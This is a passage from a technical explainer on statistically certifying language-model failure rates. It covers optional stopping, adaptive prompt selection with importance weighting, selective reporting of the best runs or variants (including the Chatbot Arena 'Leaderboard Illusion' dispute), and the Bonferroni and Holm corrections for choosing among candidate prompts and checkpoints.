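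Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, uses this principle to justify optstop, a tool the UK AI Security Institute developed to make evaluations cheaper. The tool updates a posterior as results arrive and stops testing once the interval for a model's score is narrower than a width the user chooses. In nine trial evaluations with 97 percent intervals and a width of five percentage points, it would have cut 57 to 97 percent of the planned tests, and the average score changed by only 0.6 percentage points.

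### What the posterior rescues

*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) separates three claims people make when they say Bayesian methods can handle optional stopping. One is that the posterior doesn't depend on the stopping rule, which is true if the prior doesn't depend on it either.

Another is that the posterior is calibrated. If the prior correctly describes the models under test, claims that the posterior gives a 95 percent probability are true 95 percent of the time, no matter how the tester decided when to stop.

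In the 100-model example, the evaluator issues a certificate at the first of the four opportunities. The table shows how much the probability that a certified model meets the target depends on the prior, using two priors.

| Result at the time of the certificate | Uniform prior | Prior that matches the 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 299 prompts | 95 percent | 69 percent |
| 1 failure in 473 | 95 percent | 54 percent |
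| 2 failures in 628 | 95 percent | 33 percent |
| 3 failures in 773 | 95 percent | 16 percent |

The right-hand column gives the true share of good models among those certified at each point. Neither column would change if the evaluator had fixed the number of prompts in advance. But a buyer who used the uniform prior would be wrong at every point, and most wrong about the models that took longest to get a certificate.

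Using a Bayesian posterior does not restore the 95 percent coverage lost by stopping when the result looks good. Suppose a tester starts with a uniform prior and issues a certificate as soon as the posterior probability that the failure rate is below 1 percent reaches 95 percent. The tester can then stop one prompt earlier than with the ordinary bound, at 298 prompts with no failures, 472 with one, 627 with two or 772 with three. A model that fails on exactly 1 percent of prompts has a 10.8 percent chance of being certified by prompt 772, and that chance still rises to 100 percent if testing continues indefinitely.

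The third claim is about error rates. Bayesians measure evidence with the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Hendriksen and colleagues show that if the tester wants to reject a single failure rate, and that rate is the true one, the Bayes factor against it has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. The gambler's wealth is a Bayes factor of this kind, so on this point Bayesians and their critics can use the same test.

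If the hypothesis covers many failure rates, the 5 percent limit holds only on average over the prior. In the running example, that average can be badly misleading. With a uniform prior, the typical model above the target fails on about half of all prompts, so a few clean prompts are enough to rule it out. The Bayes factor in favour of "below 1 percent" reaches 20 after only 18 clean prompts. A model that fails on exactly 1 percent of prompts has an 83 percent chance of passing all 18.

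Hendriksen and colleagues therefore advise caution with Bayesian methods when the stakes are high and the prior was chosen partly for convenience. They also exclude priors that depend on the data or the stopping plan, because the stopping rule principle doesn't apply to such priors. This exclusion affects optstop, whose model for repeated attempts at a single question uses a data-dependent prior.

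Pilditch states that a narrow interval can still have poor coverage. In a simulation of the statistical model behind optstop, nominal 94 percent intervals contained the true value only about 80 percent of the time. Pilditch attributes the gap to small samples rather than a flaw in the model. With coverage that low, these intervals can't replace a certificate with guaranteed coverage.

The tool has a safeguard against stopping before a rare event appears, but it works only when the measured score is below 1 percent. A tester looking for rare failures would have to score each failure as a success, because otherwise a model with no failures scores 100 percent and the safeguard stays off.

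Even a Bayesian may need to know why a test stopped. *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (2017) considers an experimenter who stops only when the evidence favours one side. This bias alone doesn't change the posterior. But if the experimenter chose the rule because of data that nobody else has seen, the choice is evidence, and an outsider who ignores it will get the wrong posterior. A developer who has tested a model privately for months has such data, so a buyer needs to know what the developer had seen when choosing the stopping rule.

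## What happens if later prompts are chosen in the light of earlier answers?

A tester can use earlier answers to choose later prompts, as well as to decide when to end the test. A tester who sees a failure on a tax question may send more tax questions, and one who sees ten good answers about cooking may move on to another topic. Statisticians call this adaptive sampling. It is a sensible way to look for failures, but it invalidates the ordinary bound even if the tester fixed the number of prompts in advance.

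In the 299-prompt calculation, a borderline model has a 0.99 chance of passing each prompt, whatever happened on the earlier ones. That is correct only if each prompt is drawn independently from the stated distribution. If the tester picks prompts based on earlier answers, the chance may be 0.999 for one prompt and 0.9 for another, and the number of failures no longer follows the binomial distribution.

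This condition applies to whole test items. An automated attacker may adapt its second message to the model's first reply, as long as the whole conversation counts as one item with one verdict and the next conversation starts afresh under the same rule.

### Ordinary prompts and hard prompts

Suppose 90 percent of the prompts in the stated distribution are ordinary, and a model fails on 0.1 percent of them. The other 10 percent are hard, and the model fails on 10 percent of those. Its failure rate is

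$$0.9\times 0.001+0.1\times 0.1=0.0109,$$

or 1.09 percent, so a "below 1 percent" certificate would be false. The table shows what happens if the tester drifts towards one group.

| Hard prompts in the test | Expected share of failures | Chance of 299 prompts with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 percent | 74 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.2 percent | 55 percent |
| 5 percent | 0.6 percent | 17 percent |
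| 10 percent, as stated | 1.09 percent | 3.8 percent |
| 50 percent | 5.05 percent | about 1 in 5 million |

A rule that looks reasonable can cause a large drift. Suppose the tester draws from the stated distribution until the model has passed five hard prompts, concludes that the model handles hard prompts well, and then sends only ordinary ones. The model passes five hard prompts with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, and the remaining 294 prompts, all ordinary, with probability 75 percent. It therefore gets a false certificate 44 percent of the time.

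Drift toward harder prompts produces false alarms. If the tester responds to early failures by making half the prompts hard, the model should fail about 15 times in 299. The ordinary lower bound for 15 failures is 3.1 percent, nearly three times the true rate.

A larger test doesn't fix this. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) study leaderboards that use earlier votes to choose which two models to compare next. They point out that if a method ignores that some pairs were more likely to be chosen than others, and its formula for people's preferences isn't exactly right, it can produce the wrong ranking even with unlimited data.

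### Replacing "unfair" prompts

Some testers look at a failed reply, decide that the prompt was unfair, and replace it with another prompt. This is also adaptive sampling, because whether a prompt is replaced depends on the model's answer. A tester who replaced every failed prompt would record no failures, and so would certify any model that sometimes passes, even if it usually fails.

Suppose the tester reviews only the failed prompts and replaces half of them. For the model above, this lowers the share of failures among the prompts that count from 1.09 to 0.55 percent and raises the chance of a false certificate from 3.8 to 19 percent.

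Some prompts are broken, for example because the answer key is wrong. To exclude these, the tester can write a rule in advance and have someone apply it to every prompt without seeing the replies. That means reviewing about 300 prompts instead of a handful, and the certificate then covers only the prompts that the rule allows.

### Finding a failure and failing to find one

A failure proves that the model can fail, no matter how the tester found it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, gave the language model gpt-oss-20b a school problem about juggling balls, with many different numbers filled in. When two-sevenths of 84 golf balls were blue, the model answered 12 instead of 24. The fraction two-sevenths appeared in about 82 percent of the model's failures on the problem. A developer can use this discovery without knowing how often such questions come up.

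A search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret. It can be weaker evidence than a random test that finds none, even if the searchers tried difficult prompts. Suppose another model fails on 1.2 percent of ordinary prompts, which make up 90 percent of all prompts, and never on hard ones. Its failure rate is 1.08 percent, yet a team that sends only hard prompts will see no failures even in a million attempts.

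A search that finds no failures supports a bound on the failure rate over the stated distribution only if the tester knows how likely each prompt was to be selected and uses those probabilities in the calculation. Every kind of prompt must also have had some chance of being selected. People who attack a model by intuition can't supply these probabilities.

### Weighting the results

When the tester does know the probabilities, weights can correct for the drift. The weight of a prompt x is its probability under the stated distribution, P(x), divided by its probability in the test, Q(x). If half the test prompts come from each group, an ordinary prompt has a weight of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and a hard prompt has one of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

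In a test of 10,000 prompts, the model should fail on about 5 of the 5,000 ordinary prompts and 500 of the 5,000 hard ones. The raw share of failures is 5.05 percent. The weighted share is

$$\frac{5\times 1.8+500\times 0.2}{10{,}000}=\frac{109}{10{,}000}=1.09\text{ percent}.$$

This works because the test probabilities cancel. If f(x) is the probability that the model fails on prompt x, the expected weighted result is

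$$\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,f(x)=\sum_x P(x)f(x)=p.$$

The tester can change Q after every answer, as long as they set the new probabilities before drawing the next prompt. If a failure leads them to raise the probability of drawing a hard prompt to 80 percent, the weights become 4.5 for easy prompts and 0.125 for hard ones, and the expected result for the next prompt is still 1.09 percent.

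A weighted failure can count as 1.8 or 0.2, so the Clopper-Pearson formula no longer applies and the tester needs another method.

### A valid adaptive test, step by step

*CELEUS* (2026) describes such a method for a fixed pool of N prompts, such as a benchmark. In a pass-or-fail test, each prompt scores 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure.

1. Before the test, a program assigns every prompt a guess at its score without using the correct answer. The guess may come from a smaller model, or from how certain the tested model seems.
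2. In each round, the program gives every remaining prompt a selection probability. It can use all earlier results, and it favours prompts where the guess is likely to be wrong. In the main experiments, no prompt's probability could fall below 40 percent of what an even draw would give it.
3. The program draws a prompt with these probabilities and obtains its true score.
4. It combines the new score with everything known so far to produce an estimate for that round.
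5. It tests every possible failure rate by betting against it, and rules out a rate when the gambler's wealth reaches 40.
6. It widens the remaining interval to allow for the pool being only a sample of possible prompts, and stops when the interval is narrow enough.

The weighting happens in the fourth step. Let $\ell_j$ be the true score of prompt j, $g_j$ the guess, and $q_i$ the probability with which the program selected prompt i. The estimate is

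$$S_t=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{tested before}}\ell_j+\sum_{\text{not yet tested}}g_j\right)+\frac{\ell_i-g_i}{N q_i}.$$

The first part is what the pool's failure rate would be if all the remaining guesses were right. The second part uses the error in one guess to correct the first. Averaging the correction over all the prompts the program might have drawn cancels $q_i$ and gives the total error of the remaining guesses divided by N. The expected value of $S_t$ is therefore the pool's true failure rate, however bad the guesses are and however the earlier answers influenced the selection.

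In the two-group example, every guess is set to zero and each group gets half the probability. A failure in the first round then counts as 1.8 for an ordinary prompt and 0.2 for a hard one, as before.

Each estimate has the right average given the past, so bets against the true failure rate are fair. Ville's inequality therefore limits the chance that the program ever rules out that rate. The threshold is 40 instead of 20 because this step uses only half of the 5 percent error allowance.

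The other half covers the widening in the sixth step, which adds a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.025)}{2N}}$$

on each side. For a pool of 68,221 prompts, this is 0.57 percentage points. For a pool of fewer than about 21,900, it is more than one percentage point, so the method could not certify "below 1 percent" for new prompts even if the model passed the entire pool. A certificate that covers only random draws from the pool itself doesn't need this margin.

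### How much the method saves

*CELEUS* compares the method with Cer-Eval, an earlier one that regroups prompts as results come in, even though its proof assumes the groups are fixed in advance. In simulations with a nominal error rate of 5 percent, Cer-Eval's interval missed the true value 16.1 percent of the time when the test stopped, compared with 2.1 percent for the new method's interval.

The main experiments used the benchmarks SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive), MMLU (answering academic multiple-choice questions), and AG News (identifying the topic of a news story). The table gives the median number of scores needed for an interval five percentage points wide.

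| Benchmark | Standard betting method, even sampling | New method, even sampling and no guesses | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method needed 54 to 62 percent fewer scores than the standard one, but sampling evenly without guesses achieved 62 to 82 percent of that saving. Adaptive selection on its own reduced the variance of the round-by-round estimates by 27 percent on SST-2, 20 percent on MMLU and 5 percent on AG News.

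Without the weights, the estimated failure rate stayed about one percentage point off on SST-2 and MMLU, and two points off on AG News. For a certificate with a 1 percent target, an error of one point is as large as the target.

In another experiment, the method measured the toxicity of a model's continuations of 99,442 text fragments. It needed 529 scores instead of about 746, or 29 percent fewer. The paper acknowledges that this reduction may be overstated, because it comes from the best of five settings tried on the same data.

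The selection rule reduces the number of scores needed, which matters most when people have to provide them. On the three benchmarks, it used the tested model's output for every prompt in the pool, so the model had to run just as many times. An interval five points wide is also far too wide for a 1 percent target.

### Guarantees and estimates

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* also guarantees coverage at every sample size when earlier answers influence the choice of questions. It uses the records of older models to predict which questions a new model will get right. If the predictions are wrong, the guarantee still holds, but the interval narrows more slowly.

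Its experiments give little support for adaptive selection. In simulations with 500 questions, the betting version needed many more questions with an adaptive rule than with even sampling, even when the program was given the model's true chance of success on each question. When the program used predictions instead, no rule was best in all five simulated settings, but betting with even sampling was competitive in every one.

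Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, prove a one-sided bound on the chance that the next task reveals a new type of failure. The bound holds for adaptive testing when the selection probabilities are known. A model could do well on this measure and still fail often in ways the tester has already seen, so the bound can't replace a limit on the failure rate. Their experiments used even sampling, so they didn't test the adaptive version.

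Kim and colleagues estimate the rates of much rarer failures, but without guaranteed coverage. To measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million, a tester would need about 10 million random prompts. They reduce this number by learning which prompts tend to cause failures. Their program tries random versions of a maths problem, notes which names and numbers appear in the failures, and makes those more likely in the next round. After ten rounds, it mixes in some draws from the original distribution and weights the results.

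The savings vary widely. On one problem with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, random sampling needed 156 times as many test cases as the method when the model's answer was a majority vote of 16 replies, but only slightly more when it was a vote of four. In many other cases, random sampling needed one to five times as many. The method works best when a few inputs cause most of the failures, and voting helps because it removes random mistakes.

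Kim and colleagues' 99 percent intervals assume that the weighted average follows a bell curve. They checked this by repeating each test 100 times, and reported only settings where at least 98 of the intervals contained the true failure rate. A method with 96 percent coverage would pass that check about 23 percent of the time. A tester with a new model can't run the check, because it requires knowing the true failure rate. The program also learns only from failures, so for models that never failed, Kim and colleagues went back to exact binomial bounds.

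*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also estimates the probability of rare failures. Its method adapts while replies are being generated, moving computation towards unfinished replies that seem likely to end in a failure.

### Does random sampling waste effort on easy prompts?

In the two-group example, nine out of ten prompts are ordinary, and the model almost never fails on them. Whether it is wasteful to send them in that proportion depends on the purpose of the test. The table compares random sampling with tests that contain more hard prompts. The third column is for estimating the failure rate of the model in the example, and the last is for certifying any model that passes every prompt.

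| Hard prompts in the test | Weight of an ordinary failure | Prompts for an equally precise estimate, relative to random sampling | Clean prompts needed to certify "below 1 percent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent, as stated | 1 | 1 | 299 |
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 0.32 | 538 |
| 90 percent | 9 | 0.84 | 2,695 |
| 95 percent | 18 | 1.6 | 5,391 |
| 99 percent | 90 | 7.6 | 26,961 |

For an estimate, an even split between the groups is close to ideal and needs about a third as many prompts. But a group that rarely appears in the test gets a very large weight, so one failure in it can outweigh all the other results. If 99 percent of the prompts are hard, a test of 1,000 includes only about ten ordinary ones. The estimate is usually close to 1 percent, but in about one test in 100 an ordinary prompt fails and adds nine percentage points.

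Random sampling needs the fewest prompts for a clean certificate because the tester doesn't know in advance where a model fails. A model that fails on 1.11 percent of ordinary prompts and no hard ones has a failure rate of 1 percent. In a test split evenly between ordinary and hard prompts, it fails on only 0.56 percent of the prompts, so it takes 538 clean prompts to limit its chance of passing to 5 percent. Any other departure from the stated distribution also makes some kind of failure harder to catch.

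The comparison changes if the model fails during the test. Suppose a gambler bets that the failure rate is below 1 percent, and multiplies their wealth by $1+\tfrac12(0.01-w)$ after a failure with weight $w$ and by 1.005 after a pass. With an even split, this test needs 601 prompts if the model never fails. Each failure on a hard prompt adds 21 prompts, and each failure on an ordinary prompt adds 453. The unweighted betting test described earlier needs 332 prompts if the model never fails, and 255 more for each failure. The even split therefore helps only if the model fails several times and nearly always on hard prompts.

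Testers can keep weights from growing too large by drawing some prompts from the stated distribution throughout testing. If each prompt has at least a 1 in B chance of being drawn from that distribution, no weight can exceed B. Asiaee uses this kind of mixture and warns that a naive average under adaptive sampling "estimates the wrong population". In the simple confidence sequence that Asiaee adapts for weighted results, the margin is proportional to the largest possible weight, so doubling that weight requires roughly four times as many trials for the same margin.

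For a "below 1 percent" certificate, it is usually better to separate the search for failures from the certification. The tester can draw 299 random prompts for the certificate, search as adaptively as they like with other prompts, and report both results without adding the counts. If the developer changes the model because of what the search found, the new model needs its own certificate. A buyer who cares mainly about hard prompts can also ask for a certificate covering only those, which takes another 299 clean prompts drawn from the hard group.

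## What happens if only the best of several certification runs is reported?

The 95 percent confidence level no longer holds if a tester repeats the test and reports only the best run, even if every run uses a number of prompts fixed in advance and draws them at random. Suppose a developer runs one model through the 299-prompt test ten times, with fresh prompts each time, and publishes a run without failures. Every run followed the rules, but the developer chose which one to publish after seeing the results.

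A model that fails on exactly 1 percent of prompts has a 4.95 percent chance of passing any one run. The chance that it passes at least one of m independent runs is

$$1-(1-0.99^{299})^m.$$

| True failure rate | 1 run | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 5.0 percent | 22 percent | 40 percent | 64 percent |
| 1.1 percent | 3.7 percent | 17 percent | 31 percent | 53 percent |
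| 2 percent | 0.24 percent | 1.2 percent | 2.4 percent | 4.7 percent |

Repeated runs raise the chance of a false certificate far less for a model that fails 2 percent of the time. It takes 22 runs for that chance to exceed 5 percent.

But that chance keeps rising with each new run, because a developer who starts again discards the earlier failures. If a tester extends a single run instead, those failures stay in the count, and a model with a 2 percent failure rate never has more than a 0.3 percent chance of getting a certificate. Littlewood and Wright point out that any system, however unreliable, will eventually pass a test it can retake indefinitely.

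The main obstacle is the number of prompts needed, and it is a low one. The developer can abandon each run at its first failure, so a model that fails 1 percent of the time needs only about 1,900 prompts, on average, to produce a clean run. The average rises to about 21,000 prompts at a failure rate of 2 percent, which is still practical, and to about 92 million at 5 percent.

### Honest ways to run the test more than once

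The easiest remedy is for the developer to tell someone in advance which run will count. They can then do any number of practice runs. Lee fixed the random seeds for each event-stream test and also reported the later runs, including the one that missed the target.

Another remedy is to pool the runs. Ten runs of 299 make 2,990 prompts, and the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the failure rate stays below 1 percent with up to 20 failures. Pooling also makes good models more likely to pass. A model that fails on 0.5 percent of prompts has only a 22 percent chance of answering 299 prompts without a failure, but about a 92 percent chance of failing no more than 20 times in 2,990.

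The developer has to fix the number of runs beforehand, because adding runs until the total looks good is optional stopping. The betting test, however, remains valid with optional stopping. Lee's three runs contain two failures in 1,071 streams. With two failures, a gambler who had bet from the start on a failure rate of 0.1 percent would have needed only 842 streams to certify "below 1 percent".

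The developer can also report the best run and correct for the number of runs. With ten runs, each may have a tenth of the permitted 5 percent chance of error, or 0.5 percent. Since 0.99^528 is just under 0.5 percent, the reported run needs 528 clean prompts instead of 299.

| Runs to choose from | Clean prompts needed in the reported run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 299 |
| 5 | 459 |
| 10 | 528 |
| 20 | 597 |
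| 100 | 757 |
| 1,000 | 986 |

Increasing the number of runs tenfold adds only about 229 prompts to the required sample. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which studies certificates for systems that answer only when they are confident enough, describes testing multiple candidates as the milder of the sample-size problems it considers. The required sample grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but it can grow much faster when the true error rate is close to the target.

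For repeated runs of one model, though, pooling the results works better than correcting for the number of runs. Ten runs of 528 take up to 5,280 prompts, and a model that fails 0.5 percent of the time has only a 52 percent chance of getting through at least one of them without a failure. With pooling, the same model has a 92 percent chance of passing with 2,990 prompts. The correction is useful when the runs test different models, because they have no common failure rate to pool.

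### Choosing among checkpoints, prompts and judges

Developers usually have several candidates to choose from, because they save checkpoints (copies of a model at different stages of training) and try different system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message). If ten checkpoints each fail on 1 percent of prompts, and the developer runs a separate 299-prompt test on each, the chance that at least one passes is again 40 percent. A developer who releases one that passed has had ten chances at a false certificate, even though each checkpoint was tested only once.

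Choosing the best candidate is still sensible. If one checkpoint fails 0.1 percent of the time and the other nine fail 2 percent of the time, there is only a 2 percent chance that at least one of the nine will pass, so a checkpoint that passes is probably the good one. Selection does the most harm when all the candidates have failure rates close to the target.

A developer could also score the same 299 replies with ten judges and report the judge who found no failures. That judge may be lenient and count fewer replies as failures, so the certificate may be true but still mislead a buyer who has a stricter standard in mind. The result may also be due to chance. If the model fails 1 percent of the time by every judge's standard, the developer is picking the judge who happened to find no failures in this sample.

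The same applies to choosing a prompt distribution. A developer who tests ten topics and certifies only the one without failures has had ten chances to get a clean run, even though the certificate covers one topic. Five checkpoints, two system prompts and two judges make 20 combinations, and if the developer is free to report any of them, the reported one needs 597 clean prompts.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

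The best-documented case of this kind comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models. Visitors enter a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each AI model's strength from its wins and losses against the others.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies were privately testing many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and publishing only the score of the one they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

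One paper simulated the effect by drawing variants from a family with an average score of 1200 and keeping the highest score. Its summary of findings reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but its main text reports about 50 points from testing 20. The two figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because the best of 20 should gain at least as much on average as the best of ten.

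Arena, which runs the site, replied that the size of this gain depends entirely on how widely Singh and colleagues chose to spread the variants. In Arena's own simulation, testing 50 variants added about 11 points after 3,000 votes. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena argues that the original simulation fails to separate real differences between variants from luck in the voting. Benchmarks are meant to help companies find their best variant, and only the gain from luck makes a published score misleading.

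That distinction is sound, and it applies equally to checkpoints with different failure rates, but the luck isn't negligible. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena answered that the error margins overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but ordinary noise is enough to inflate the best of many scores. The margins were about 21 points on either side. If those are 95 percent intervals, the highest score among ten identical copies would exceed the model's true score by about 17 points on average.

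Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard. The critics recommended that the site publish every score and limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time.

Arena's own remedy is to keep collecting votes after a model's release, which gradually reduces the effect of a lucky start. Arena said it would mark a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. A failure-rate certificate gets no such correction, because nobody adds new prompts to the 299 after publication.

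### How many hidden variants would undo a claim?

An outsider who wants to correct a published score usually doesn't know how many variants the company tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (September 2026) instead calculated how many hidden variants a company could have tested before its published lead over a rival stopped being convincing.

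They assume the worst case, in which every variant is exactly as good as the rival and any lead is luck. Each variant's lead then has a shared part G, which is the same for all of them, and an individual part. The probability that the best of k variants leads by more than m is

$$P(M>m)=E_G\!\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-G}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)^{k}\right].$$

Here ρ is the correlation between any two variants' scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The expression in brackets is the probability that at least one of k independent individual parts is large enough, and E averages this probability over the shared part.

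Similar variants inflate a score less because the shared part raises or lowers them all together. A company that picks the best variant gains only from the individual parts, which shrink as ρ grows. In Yang and Chen's examples, the best of 27 related variants needs the same lead as the best of 5 to 19 independent ones.

The result for each claim is a sensitivity curve, which shows the largest number of hidden variants for which the claim still holds at each assumed minimum correlation between them. If the curve is at 17 for a correlation of 0.56, the claim still holds with 17 hidden variants, as long as every pair of them has a correlation of at least 0.56. The curve does not estimate how many variants the company actually tested.

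The correlation is hard to estimate even with full access to the variants. For five versions of a small Qwen model, Yang and Chen measured a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the test questions, but 0.46 when they averaged the GSM8K and MMLU scores with equal weight. GSM8K, which has 1,319 maths problems, accounted for 91 percent of the random variation in that average, and the versions agreed much less on it than on MMLU's 14,042 questions. When Yang and Chen treated whole MMLU subjects as the random units instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92.

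An analysis of 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that a model was better than a neighbouring one from another provider found that 391 lacked statistical support, even before any correction for hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, while an ordinary one-sided test at the 5 percent level requires 1.64. The 391 rankings may still be correct, but the benchmarks couldn't separate models that close together. Hidden selection was therefore a secondary problem for almost all of the claims.

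It did matter for the top-ranked model, whose lead was 2.61 standard errors. That lead can withstand 11 hidden variants whatever their correlation, and 13 to 17 under the main correlations Yang and Chen considered, but not 27. They took 27 from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena and had no evidence that anyone had tested hidden variants for this leaderboard.

### What carries over to failure rates

Yang and Chen's formula doesn't apply directly to a certification test with no failures. It assumes bell-shaped errors, which is a bad approximation when the failure count is zero. It also allows for random error in the rival's score, while a certificate compares a model with a fixed target. The effect of similarity still applies to certification, and we can calculate it exactly in a simple case.

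Suppose ten variants each fail on 1 percent of prompts, and all are tested on the same 299 prompts. Half of each variant's failures are on prompts that all ten fail, and the other half occur independently across variants. The chance that the sample contains none of the shared failures is 0.995^299, or 22.3 percent. If it contains none, each variant has a 22.2 percent chance of avoiding its own failures too, so the chance that at least one of the ten has no failures is 91.8 percent. The overall chance that at least one variant has no failures is the product of 22.3 percent and 91.8 percent, or 20.5 percent.

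| Share of failures common to all ten variants | Chance that at least one passes | Equivalent number of independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40 percent | 10 |
| half | 21 percent | 4.5 |
| four-fifths | 9 percent | 1.9 |
| all | 5 percent | 1 |

A developer with ten near-identical checkpoints therefore has much less to correct for than one with ten unrelated checkpoints. But failures are rare, so proving how similar the checkpoints are would take a lot of data. A correction that works for any degree of similarity is safer.

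### Correcting for a fixed list of candidates

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the candidates. This works because the chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are related. With ten candidates at 0.5 percent each, the chance of any false certificate is at most 5 percent. If the ten tests are independent, an exact correction would require 525 clean prompts instead of 528, so Bonferroni adds only three. With ten identical candidates, 229 of the 528 prompts are unnecessary.

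Holm's 1979 method improves on this when several candidates do well. For each candidate, the tester calculates the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed if the failure rate were exactly 1 percent, then sorts these probabilities from lowest to highest. With K candidates, the lowest must be at most 5 percent divided by K, the next at most 5 percent divided by K − 1, and so on. The tester certifies candidates in this order and stops at the first one that misses its threshold.

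For example, suppose three checkpoints each take a 473-prompt test. Two never fail and the third fails once, which gives probabilities of 0.86, 0.86 and 4.98 percent. The Bonferroni method requires each probability to be at most 1.67 percent, so the checkpoint that failed once gets no certificate. Holm's method compares the probabilities, from smallest to largest, with thresholds of 1.67, 2.5 and 5 percent, so all three checkpoints get certificates.

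The rising thresholds in Holm's method don't break the guarantee. When the tester first certifies a bad candidate by mistake, everything certified before it was good, so all the bad candidates were still on the list and the threshold was at most 5 percent divided by their number. Each bad candidate therefore has at most that chance of being the first mistake, and adding up these chances gives at most a 5 percent chance of any mistake. But the method doesn't help a developer who hopes for just one certificate at a common target, because the best candidate still has to meet the Bonferroni threshold.

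Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *StepCOPS*, use Holm's method in a setting where it does help. Their candidates are 24 configurations, which combine six language models, two system prompts and two settings for choosing words. A panel of three language models scores each reply from 0 to 100. For each configuration, they look for a high score that no more than 10 percent of its replies fall below. In failure-rate certificate terms, the target is 10 percent for every candidate, and the pass mark varies.

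The method uses 4,000 prompts to propose a floor for each of 24 configurations, then tests all the floors on 2,500 fresh prompts, using exact binomial probabilities and Holm's thresholds. It selects the configuration with the highest certified floor. That configuration may not have the strongest test result, so Holm's less strict thresholds for weaker results can change the choice.

Over 500 trials, the selected configuration's floor was valid 96.4 percent of the time, above the guaranteed 95 percent. Holm's method certified an average of 10.8 configurations per trial, compared with 7.4 for Bonferroni, and raised the selected configuration's floor from 60.9 to 62.4. The method selected nothing in 2.4 percent of trials. The floors describe the panel's scores, and Shihab and colleagues stress that they don't guarantee safety as a human would judge it.

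### Fresh prompts for the chosen candidate

A developer who needs only one certificate can avoid the correction. They use one set of prompts to choose a candidate by any method, then test that candidate once on 299 fresh prompts. Luck in the second sample can't affect the choice, because nobody has seen that sample when the choice is made.

With ten candidates, a developer might run 100 prompts on each and then 299 on the winner, for a total of 1,299. Testing all ten at the corrected level would take up to 5,280. The winner may fail the final test, and testing the runner-up would then be a second attempt. The developer has to plan for that possibility, for instance by allowing 2.5 percent error and requiring 368 clean prompts for each attempt.

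Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, compare a fixed list of candidate prompts with one that grows during testing. The prompts are for a guardrail, a filter that blocks attacks on an AI system. Their guardrail is a language model whose system prompt specifies what to block, and its failure rate is the share of attacks it lets through. They want the prompt that lets through the most harmless messages while giving 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below a limit.

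The first method, CPS, writes 20 prompts using training examples, freezes the list, and computes a Clopper-Pearson bound for each prompt on separate examples. A Bonferroni correction splits the permitted 10 percent chance of error equally among the prompts, so each gets 0.5 percent. On Deepset, one of the two smaller datasets, the certification sample has 149 attacks. A prompt can miss at most five of them and still be certified as having a missed-attack rate below 10 percent, whereas it could miss nine if it were the only candidate.

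CPS certified no prompt in four of 12 test settings, including both Deepset settings with a 10 percent limit. One reason is the correction, and another is that a frozen list may not contain a good enough prompt.

### Candidates rewritten after each result

Developers naturally look at what went wrong, rewrite the prompt, and test it again on the same examples. The Bonferroni argument then no longer applies, because it requires a list of candidates that doesn't depend on the test data. A developer who sees which attacks got through can write a prompt that blocks those attacks but does no better on new ones.

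Using fresh examples for every rewrite would solve the problem but use up a lot of labelled data. Jawad and colleagues' second method, CRISP, instead uses a reusable holdout, a set of test examples that the search can consult only through a program that limits what the search can learn from them. For each new prompt, the program works as follows.

1. It computes an upper bound on the missed-attack rate from the training examples. If this is above the limit, it rejects the prompt without touching the holdout.
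2. Otherwise it computes a bound from the holdout. If the training bound is the higher of the two, it releases the training bound, so the search learns only that the check succeeded.
3. If the holdout bound is at least as high, the program releases a rounded version of the holdout estimate with a margin added, and records a failed check.

After each failed check, the program has to use a higher confidence level, until eventually it can't give a useful answer and the search stops.

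The guarantee relies on counting the prompts that the search could write. Each answer takes one of a limited number of values, so the whole exchange can go only a limited number of ways, and each leads to a particular next prompt. The program again uses the Bonferroni correction, dividing the permitted error among all of these possible prompts, including those that the search never writes. Rounding the answers keeps the number of possible prompts small enough for this to be practical.

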